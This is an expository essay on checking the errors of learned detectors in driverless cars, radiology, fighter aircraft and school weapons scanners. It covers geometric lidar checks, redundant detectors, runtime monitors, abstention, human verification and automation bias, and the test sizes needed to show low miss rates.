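The central theorem assumes flat ground, an upright obstacle and exact distance measurements. Under these assumptions, the algorithm always detects an obstacle tall enough for at least two beams to hit. Let α be the slope from the last point on the ground to the first point on the obstacle. The next point on the obstacle is directly above the first, at a slope of 90 degrees. The slope therefore changes by α and then by 90 − α. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, far above the 10-degree threshold.

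If only one beam hits the obstacle, there is no second change, and α itself must exceed 10 degrees. For example, if the last ground point is one metre in front of the obstacle, the beam has to hit the obstacle at least 18 centimetres above the road. Bansal and colleagues extend the theorem to leaning obstacles, obstacles that don't touch the ground, and hills, and calculate how much measurement noise can distort the slopes. They find that, with the lidar Waymo used for a public dataset, the algorithm detects anything at least half a metre tall within 75 metres.

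These results hold only under certain conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid must return a signal strong enough to record. Fog, rain, smoke and dust can prevent this, and so can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which at 75 metres means just under 18 centimetres.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. This rules out anything within 6.7 metres of the main lidar, where the car needs other sensors.

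Engineers can use such a guarantee to set a speed limit. If the check detects an obstacle at distance D, the car needs t seconds to react, and it brakes at a deceleration a, it can stop in time at any speed v for which

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ D.

A car that reliably detects obstacles at 75 metres can drive at up to about 98 kilometres an hour and still stop in time, assuming a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the car is certain to detect small obstacles only at 30 metres, the limit falls to about 58 kilometres an hour. A measured miss rate can't support this calculation in the same way, because it doesn't give a distance at which detection is certain.

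The researchers also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. These contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, and an automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found no misses. They attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the real object or misplaced, and ten to a vehicle that the algorithm had detected in several pieces.

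That is encouraging, but the researchers reviewed the apparent failures of an algorithm they hoped to verify, and they didn't scrutinize its 7,402 apparent successes as closely. Counting all 163 apparent failures as misses would give a miss rate of 2.2%. The test also included no fog or rain, where the theorem doesn't apply.

More importantly, neither the proof nor the test shows how often the algorithm raises false alarms. The algorithm doesn't distinguish a person from a cardboard box, so a car that brakes whenever the check detects an object will sometimes brake for harmless ones. If the learned detector may overrule the check by classifying the object as harmless, the car could again ignore a pedestrian the detector has misclassified. One compromise is to have the check slow the car gently when the two disagree and brake hard only when a collision is close. Bansal and colleagues leave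 the car's response to later work.

### What a second detector adds

The value of a second detector depends on whether it fails at the same time as the first. Suppose each misses 1% of targets. If their misses are independent, both miss the same target with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01%. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as thick fog. This shared cause alone accounts for 0.1% of targets. The remaining 0.9% of misses are still independent, so the joint miss rate is

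0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011,

or about 0.11%. It is eleven times as high as before, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Halving each detector's separate misses would lower the joint rate only to about 0.10%, whereas halving the shared misses would lower it to about 0.06%. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore usually look for a second sensor that fails in different conditions, even if it is no more accurate than the first.

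The false alarm rate depends on how the system combines the detectors. The table assumes that each detector also raises a false alarm in 1% of target-free cases, and that these false alarms are independent.

| The system acts when | Misses, if independent | Misses, if a tenth share a cause | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only detector reports a target | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two does | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.99% |
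| Both of two do | 1.99% | 1.89% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three do | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.03% |

Letting either detector trigger the action nearly doubles the false alarms, and requiring both to agree nearly doubles the misses. A majority vote among three detectors reduces both kinds of error but requires another sensor. Even with the vote, the miss rate can't fall below 0.1% while the shared cause remains.

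Nobody knows in advance what fraction of the first detector's misses the second will share. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for a British defence laboratory, recommend that engineers list "defeaters", reasons why a claim in a safety case might not hold. For the claim that a second detector catches the first one's misses, defeaters might include a shared power supply, training images from the same city, or a dirty windscreen in front of both cameras. The list helps engineers remove the shared causes they can think of, but they still have to guess about the rest.

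### Monitors that look for disagreement

A second detector can also provide warnings about the first. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) built runtime monitors for Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and tested them in a driving simulator. Apollo finds obstacles separately with a camera, a lidar and a radar, then merges the results. Every 0.3 seconds, the monitor compares each pair of outputs. It checks whether they contain the same number of obstacles in the area both sensors cover, whether the positions agree to within 2.5 metres, and whether the obstacles are of the same class.

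A failed comparison shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. The researchers tried several methods of identifying the fault from the pattern of failed comparisons. The best overall, a probabilistic method, correctly judged whether a particular fault was present 93.3% of the time. That figure overstates how well it detected faults, because most components were working most of the time. In one reported comparison, 85% of the faults it flagged were real, but it found only 67% of the faults that occurred.

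Noticing that something is wrong is easier than identifying which sensor is faulty. A simple rule that raised the alarm after any failed comparison was right 89% of the time, about as often as the probabilistic method when both were judged on the sensors' outputs. That may be good enough if the car's only response is to stop. Identifying the faulty sensor matters more if the car is meant to keep driving without it.

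In one simulated scene, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view, and for a few metres only the camera and the lidar covered it. Both missed it, so their outputs matched and the monitor stopped reporting a fault until the radar detected the deer again. Stopping at the first alarm would still have saved the deer, but a monitor that had only a camera and a lidar would have found no disagreement over those few metres.

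The researchers repeated the scene ten times in different light and weather. The alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, and the monitor raised no false alarms. Ten runs of one simulated scene are too few to tell how often the monitor would stop a real car for no reason.

Antonante and colleagues also calculated how many simultaneous faults their comparisons can identify with certainty. The number is five if a comparison always fails when at least one of its inputs is faulty, but three if a comparison may pass when all its inputs are faulty, as happened with the deer. Under their weakest assumption about the comparisons, there is no guarantee. The guarantee therefore depends on how reliable the comparisons are, which engineers have to establish separately.

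### Monitors that look for the unfamiliar

Comparing learned detectors doesn't reveal a mistake they all make about an object missing from their training data. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two monitors. One compares the detectors' outputs, but only for objects in a zone around the car that grows with its speed, so that a disagreement about a distant parked car doesn't cause a stop. The other checks for scenes unlike the training data. If it finds one, the car is supposed to switch to a simpler system without machine learning, which groups lidar points and recognises vehicles and pedestrians by their shape and size.

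The researchers tested the monitors separately on a Volkswagen in a German car park. In the first test, they put a box with a picture of a car on the road. The camera's detector classified it as a truck, while the lidar's detector didn't recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. With only two detectors there was no majority, so the monitor couldn't determine which was right and could only stop the car.

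In the second test, a person lay on the road in front of the car. The detector had learned to recognise pedestrians, but its training data contained none in this position. The monitor flagged the scene as unfamiliar and the car stopped. The researchers then retrained the detector on the recording. When they repeated the test, the detector recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

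These demonstrations show that the monitors can work, but not how often, because Aslam and colleagues report no miss rates or false-alarm rates. The second test is also easier to pass than it looks, because they retrained the detector on the test scene. The detector may still miss someone who lies at a different angle or under a blanket. Retraining could even make such a miss more dangerous if the monitor now classes people on the ground as familiar.

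The monitor for unfamiliar scenes is itself learned, so it can fail in ways nobody foresaw. The researchers also haven't yet validated the switch to the simpler system, the step that most clearly puts this section's view into practice. That system represents pedestrians as cylinders, so it might not recognise a person lying on the road either, in which case switching to it would help less than stopping.

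### When the detector declines to decide

A detector can also abstain, passing a case to a person or to a safe default. Abstention lowers the error rate on the cases it does decide, provided that it abstains mainly on cases it would have got wrong. Suppose a detector makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and its developers let it abstain where it is least confident. The results might look like this:

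| Share of cases decided | Errors on those cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1.00% |
| 90% | 40 | 0.44% |
| 70% | 20 | 0.29% |
| 50% | 12 | 0.24% |

Abstaining on the first 1,000 cases avoids 60 errors, or one for every 17 cases handed to somebody else. The next 2,000 abstentions avoid one error per 100 cases, and the 2,000 after that only one per 250. The numbers are invented, but one would expect this pattern if the detector's confidence is informative. If it abstained at random, its error rate would stay at 1% no matter how few cases it decided.

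Where to stop depends on the costs. Let q be the probability that the detector's decision would be wrong, C_error the cost of a wrong decision and C_abstain the cost of passing the case on. Deciding has an expected cost of q × C_error, so the detector should abstain when

q > C_abstain / C_error.

If misreading an X-ray is 500 times as bad as using a radiologist's time to read it, the software should leave the X-ray to a radiologist whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.2%. ChestLink refers X-rays to radiologists in roughly this way.

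The rule depends on how accurately the detector estimates q. The detector makes the 12 errors in the last row of the table with high confidence, so no reasonable amount of abstention removes them. Unforeseen failures may well be of this kind, so people who hold this view also want a separate monitor.

Abstaining is also riskier in some settings than in others. A radiologist can read a difficult X-ray the next day, but a car that abstains at 100 kilometres an hour must do something immediately. If it stops in its lane, another car may hit it. The defibrillator software described earlier abstained nearly twice as often on fibrillation as on all rhythms together, so the patients who most needed a quick decision were more likely to wait for one.

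### A precedent from fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used an automatic check with narrow authority since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. Auto GCAS contains no learned detector, but it is a simpler component that can overrule one nobody can verify, in this case the pilot.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

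The designers of the ground collision avoidance system (GCAS) ranked its requirements, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the order as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions ranks last even though it is the system's purpose. Pilots often fly close to the ground deliberately, and the FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction* explains that needless interventions could distract or disorient them. A pilot who expects such interventions may also switch the system off, so that it can't prevent any collisions.

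Because of this ranking, the system waits until a human pilot would already have begun to pull up, then makes an extremely agile manoeuvre "at the last second" (Suplisson, 2015, *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*). According to the FAA VAIL project's *GCAS details*, a system of this type predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the height of the terrain plus a safety margin. If the path is too low, the system checks its own components for faults before intervening. If the instrument that measures the aircraft's attitude is faulty, for instance, it doesn't intervene, because a manoeuvre based on wrong data could cause a crash.

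The system's record looks good. *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* (Kamlet, 2018) reports that more than five F-16 pilots credited the system with saving their lives. The FAA VAIL project claims, without giving a date, that no F-16 with the system has flown into terrain under control. Neither source gives the flight hours or the number of crashes expected without the system, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the recovery of a pilot who was unconscious in a dive is much clearer evidence of a prevented accident than most safety systems have.

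Auto GCAS is a better precedent for a simple check with narrow authority than for any particular use of a learned detector. It guards against one hazard, the ground, which doesn't move. In uncertain cases, it can leave the aircraft to a pilot who is usually awake and competent. A driverless car has no such pilot, so if its check does nothing, the learned detector keeps control, possibly just as it is failing. Ranking "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" would make much less sense in a driverless car.

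### The price of the extra protection

Critics can reply that monitors also miss faults and raise false alarms, so adding one only shifts the problem to the monitor. A monitor that makes a comparison every 0.3 seconds makes 12,000 an hour. If just 0.1% of them produced a false alarm and each alarm stopped the car, it would stop 12 times an hour. Engineers can require several failed comparisons in a row before the car stops, but it then reacts later to real faults. Aircraft designers face the same trade-off. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) warns that premature interventions disrupt pilots and damage their trust, and *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025), an evaluation of a version for light aircraft, measures both protection and nuisance.

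A monitor with a 10% miss rate is still useful, because it catches 90% of the detector's failures if the two fail independently. But the monitor needs its own acceptance criteria. Simple components can also be unreliable, and Antonante and colleagues point out that conventional perception algorithms fail unexpectedly too. Bansal and colleagues' algorithm is more trustworthy because someone proved when it succeeds, though the proof applies only where its assumptions hold.

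Simple checks cover only simple hazards. A geometric check can establish that something half a metre tall is in front of a car, but not that a traffic light is red or that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. In medicine, a simple program can check whether an X-ray is blurred or shows the wrong part of the body, but no known geometric rule distinguishes a tumour from a scar. Only another learned detector or a radiologist can check a "normal" report. The other detector may miss the same abnormalities, and using a radiologist brings back the human work that the software was supposed to replace.

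Frequent abstention has the same effect. In the system proposed by Aslam and colleagues, a remote control centre takes over when a vehicle can't resolve a problem itself. Suppose each request takes an operator five minutes and the company runs 1,000 cars. If each car requests help once in 100 hours, the centre gets ten requests an hour, which one operator can just about handle. If each car requests help once an hour, the centre needs at least 84 operators. Requests would also bunch together, because fog would affect every car in the city at once. A centre staffed for an average day would then have too few operators when the most cars needed help.

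## The view that a person must verify, and whether verification reduces error

The most restrictive view is that human verification is worth the expense of operators and radiologists wherever a mistake could kill. Its supporters expect the checker to notice errors that the detector can't, and experiments can test whether that happens. Many of them also believe that someone who can answer for a grave decision should make it, even if a machine would decide equally well, which experiments can't test.

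### What a person is supposed to add

In a letter to FDA, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (ACR and RSNA, 2020) called it "premature" to approve software that interprets images without a physician's confirmation. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that the societies wanted proof that software would be as safe as the physicians it replaced. Safety included using the available context and noticing secondary findings, such as a spot on the lung of someone who came in with a broken rib. The societies also saw no way to ensure that software would stay accurate across different scanners and over time.

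The societies did welcome autonomous software that would look for signs of emphysema or osteoporosis in scans taken for other reasons and send the results to the patient's doctors. Radiologists often see these diseases, but the findings get overlooked in their reports. If the software misses a case, the patient is usually no worse off than before.

Radiologists still disagree about whether current AI is good enough to interpret chest X-rays entirely on its own. RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* describes a debate on the question at the society's 2025 meeting and an informal poll, in which 68.4% agreed with Warren Gefter that it isn't and 31.6% agreed with Saurabh Jha that it is. An informal poll is weak evidence of what radiologists in general believe, and radiologists also have a stake in the answer.

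The poll also asked about full autonomy, which is more than most products attempt. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Gefter himself said AI does well at narrow tasks such as identifying normal X-rays. Someone could therefore vote with the majority and still accept software like ChestLink.

Jha compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist verifies. The comparison is weak for a full report, because a blood counter measures a few known quantities while an X-ray may show hundreds of different things. It works better for the short report Jha proposed for portable X-rays, which would cover whether the tubes have moved, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether a lung has collapsed.

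### Laws and policies that call for human judgment

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a wanted person's face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm. An amendment has postponed the rule from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

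A second person, like a second detector, adds little if the same lookalikes fool both the first and the second. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the system's operator be one of the two people. Article 14(5) also doesn't require them to compare the faces before they learn the software's result.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than human verification as defined here, because a commander could exercise judgment by choosing where and when a weapon may search for targets, without approving each one. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version prohibits no particular weapon system. The International Committee of the Red Cross, by contrast, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous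 weapons that target people.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the American policy within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee also proposes to write the requirement for appropriate human judgment into law.

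The Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to arrest or search anyone based solely on an AI output. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised policy allows the department's chief AI officer to waive even its prohibitions, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy.

### How a check changes the two error rates

Even a good check can increase one kind of error. Suppose a detector misses a share m of targets and raises a false alarm in a share f of target-free cases. A person checks every alarm, wrongly dismisses a share d of the real ones and catches a share c of the false ones. The system then has

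miss rate = m + (1 − m) × d,

false-alarm rate = f × (1 − c).

Suppose a detector misses 5% of real cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. A person then checks each alarm, correctly rejecting 90% of the false ones but wrongly dismissing 10% of the true ones. The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, but the miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5%. The person can't recover the cases the detector missed, because they see only its alarms.

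A person who checks only the detector's alarms can reduce false alarms but may add misses. That trade-off suits a weapon, where a false alarm may kill a civilian, but not a defibrillator. A person who checks only the cases in which the detector found nothing can reduce misses but may add false alarms. To reduce both, someone must check both outputs and correct more errors than they introduce.

### When people see the machine's answer first

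*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well radiologists correct wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

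The last column combines the two published rates for those 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time. The very experienced radiologists therefore did about as well as the suggestions, and the others did worse. They corrected some of the wrong suggestions but also replaced some of the right ones.

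These numbers don't predict how many cancers a clinic would miss, since a wrong category isn't always a missed cancer and the radiologists weren't treating patients. A detector that is wrong 30% of the time is also unusually inaccurate. But people wouldn't necessarily check a more accurate detector any better, because they would rarely see it fail and so have even more reason to trust it.

The AI Act requires developers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from a chatbot. Those who saw only correct suggestions scored 84.9% on average, while those who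 saw deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. Written cases are different from images, and the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have done without the course, but the errors still lowered the scores of doctors who had taken it.

### When people decide first

One remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to commit to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so they avoided some bad advice but also rejected some good advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

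*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters if clinicians see a language model's opinion before or after giving their own. In a randomised trial of 70 clinicians working on written cases, those using conventional resources scored 75%, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 90%. The trial does not support the idea that deciding first makes people more accurate on average, at least when the AI is more accurate than they are.

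The order matters more when the machine is meant to catch the person's mistakes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for breast cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a German study that used Vara's software in this way. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. The software raised 3,959 such alerts, and 204 of these women had breast cancer. A second radiologist also read the mammograms and might have found some of these cancers anyway. Still, about one alert in 19 was for a woman with cancer, which is a high yield for a second look.

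The claim that people contribute context also has some experimental support. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether radiologists saw a patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI's predictions for the chest X-ray. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not on average, partly because radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen in the image. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

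### Rare targets and false alarms

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

The same effect appears among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a test where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

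Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect of prevalence in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, where between 2% and 28% of the images showed a given abnormality. But they measured how well readers' scores separated diseased from healthy patients over all thresholds. If rarity mainly makes readers demand more evidence before they report an abnormality, this measure would stay the same even as readers missed more abnormalities.

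Wolfe's experiment weakens the case for having a radiologist verify a good detector's "normal" reports, because as a detector improves and its errors become rarer, a person may be less likely to notice each one. In the silent trial at five NHS sites, about one normal result in 400 contained a significant miss, making such misses a quarter as common as the rarest tools in Wolfe's experiment.

People who check alarms face a different problem, since most alarms may be false even when the detector is accurate. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real. Someone who can't tell real alarms from false ones and responds to a quarter of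 them will, on average, ignore three quarters of the real ones.

Real systems can have far worse ratios. Scanners in 27 Baltimore city high schools check about 14,000 entries each morning and raise an alert on roughly 30%, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. This amounts to about 4,200 alerts a day, or more than 150 per school. School officials said the scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. Guards who have opened thousands of bags containing laptops may well check the next bag less carefully, although these figures don't show whether they do.

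### The detector, the person or both

Gefter argues that radiologists and AI make different kinds of mistakes, so they can compensate for each other. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of them flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it before deciding whether to call the woman back.

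| Who could flag a mammogram | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI found more cancers than two radiologists, as one would expect if a radiologist and the AI miss fewer of the same cancers than two radiologists do. The AI alone found almost as many as the two radiologists. The first row still doesn't show what would happen without people, because radiologists discussed the mammograms that the AI flagged and removed many of its false alarms.

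A larger Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*, report 338 cancers found with AI and 262 without it. The share of women called back unnecessarily was about the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

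Some of the additional cancers detected could be harmless, so the MASAI trial also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, many of which screening had missed. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that the AI group did much worse. The trial is strong evidence that radiologists can work well with a detector even when they see its output. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't establish whether the low-risk ones needed a radiologist.

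*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of the experiments weren't about safety, so the average shouldn't override a large trial of the actual task. But it suggests that adding a human check to a detector that already outperforms people may make the results worse.

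### The alert at Kenwood High School

A correct check can fail to stop an action, as happened in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's schools use software from Omnilert to search the images from about 9,500 cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was holding a bag of crisps while waiting for a ride home from Kenwood High School after football practice.

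The alert went through two human checks. Omnilert's own staff looked at the image first and forwarded it, and a company spokesperson later told CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that it closely resembled a gun. The school district's safety staff then looked at it and cancelled the alert. The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found* gives the timeline from school officials:

| Time | Event |
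|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's safety staff review and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports it to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive |

Officers drew their guns, handcuffed Allen and three friends, and found no weapon.

The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. She told investigators for Maryland's Inspector General for Education that she noticed the cancellation only after speaking with police. The four students claim in a lawsuit filed in November 2026 that she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on this. On either account, the safety staff had correctly cancelled the alert eleven minutes before the principal contacted the officer.

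The superintendent said humans have to verify an alert before police respond, but the system didn't enforce this. Fifteen people, ten of them in the police department, received the alert, and any of them could act on it regardless of what the safety staff decided. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and have staff view them in Omnilert's app rather than in text messages. Showing the image only to the reviewers until they confirm it would be safer still, although this would delay the response to a real gun by a minute or two.

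The software's confidence score may have made matters worse. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that the students' complaint puts the score at 90%. Anyone who read this as a 90% chance of a gun would have been badly misled, because fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police. That low share also means the reviewers had been stopping nearly all the false alarms. Without them, the police might have come to the county's schools thousands of times, so one failure doesn't show that the check was worthless.

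### When a check helps

A verifier needs enough time to form a judgment. The safety staff at Kenwood took about two minutes, which was enough. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres every second, so nobody could approve its emergency braking. Even verifiers who have enough time face pressure to work faster. At the RSNA debate, the radiologist Amy Hong cited a trial of nearly 12,000 chest X-rays in which AI assistance cut the average reading time from 189 to 160 seconds, with no significant difference in report quality. If readers went much faster, they would probably stop checking at some point. Hong also warned that reviewing and correcting a draft can be as much work as writing the report.

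The person should also have information that the detector lacks, such as a patient's history or a view from a second camera. If they see only the same blurred image and the detector's conclusion, they are likely to repeat its mistakes. Having them decide before seeing the detector's conclusion makes their judgment more independent, but the experiments don't show that it reliably improves the final decision.

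People who check for errors miss a larger share of them when errors are rare. Airports therefore add fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage, which gives screeners more to find and measures how many weapons they miss. A hospital could do the same by adding X-rays known to be abnormal, but labelled "normal", to those that radiologists verify. It could then measure what share of errors its radiologists catch, instead of assuming that they catch nearly all.

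Finally, the person's decision has to control the action. At Kenwood, preventing anyone from sending the police on a cancelled alert would have been enough. Even a check that meets all these conditions can do more harm than good if the person is much worse at the task than the detector.

### Responsibility and consent

Even if radiologists who verify a detector's reports make no fewer errors than the detector alone, supporters of verification can still argue that someone must answer for a missed tumour. Hong points out that AI can't take legal responsibility for what it reports, and that no legal framework yet assigns responsibility for findings it misses.

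It makes sense to decide in advance who is responsible for a detector's errors, but that person doesn't have to check every case. A laboratory is responsible for its blood counts even though nobody verifies each one, and the law could likewise make a hospital or manufacturer liable for a detector's errors. Requiring a person to sign off on each result can even make the assignment of blame less fair. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people are blamed for failures of automated systems over which they had little control. A radiologist who must approve 400 normal reports a day would be in this position, because they are bound to miss some of the errors.

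Responsibility is a stronger argument for human verification in war than in medicine. A manufacturer can compensate a patient's family, but money is a poor remedy for deliberately killing the wrong person. Some people also think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill someone, however rarely it errs. Having a person approve every target within seconds, without properly considering it, wouldn't answer that objection.

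Consent matters too, because people may reasonably care who decides about them. A patient who agrees to an X-ray hasn't necessarily agreed that only software will read it. A hospital could respect this by telling patients and letting them ask for a radiologist, without requiring one for everybody. A pedestrian in front of a driverless car and a student on a school camera don't have that choice. The public can consent on their behalf only through laws and elected officials, who would need to know how often the detector errs and how many of its errors a human check catches.

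## How much testing it takes to show a low error rate

Some of the proposed limits on error rates are too low to confirm by testing. A tester needs only a few dozen recordings to show that a defibrillator recognises 90% of fibrillations, but would need hundreds of millions of cases to confirm Lala's limit for city driving, 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ misses per decision. A limit that no test can confirm is useless as an acceptance criterion, because a regulator who insists on it has to refuse every detector, including the good ones. Much of the disagreement between the five views is therefore about what to do when testing can't show whether a detector meets the limit.

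### What a test without a miss proves

Suppose a detector finds all n targets in a test. If its true sensitivity is s and the targets are independent, the probability of this perfect score is sⁿ. The tester can rule out any sensitivity for which that probability is below a small number α, usually 5%. The lowest sensitivity that survives satisfies sⁿ = α, so

s = α^(1/n).

If a detector finds all 1,000 targets in a test, the lower 95% confidence bound (α = 0.05) on its detection rate is 0.05^(1/1,000) = 0.9970, which puts its miss rate below about 0.3%. For n targets without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is approximately 3/n at the same confidence level.

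If the detector misses one target, the tester rules out every miss rate m for which one miss or none would have a probability below 5%. The bound is the value of m at which

(1 − m)ⁿ + n × m × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

With 1,000 targets, one miss raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.47%, and two raise it to 0.63%. The table gives the approximate number of targets needed to show that the miss rate is below a given limit.

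| Limit on the miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 545 million | 863 million | 1.14 billion |

A good detector can easily fail a test that requires it to find 1,000 targets in a row. A detector that misses 0.1% of targets, a third of a 0.3% limit, would pass only 37% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a detector would have to miss no more than about one target in 9,500. Developers can improve their chances of passing by planning a larger test that allows a few misses.

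Developers have to set the size of the test in advance, and they can't simply keep testing new versions until one passes. Suppose a company retrains its detector after every failed test and retests it on 1,000 new targets, and a version passes only if it misses none of them. If ten successive versions each have a true miss rate of 0.3%, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

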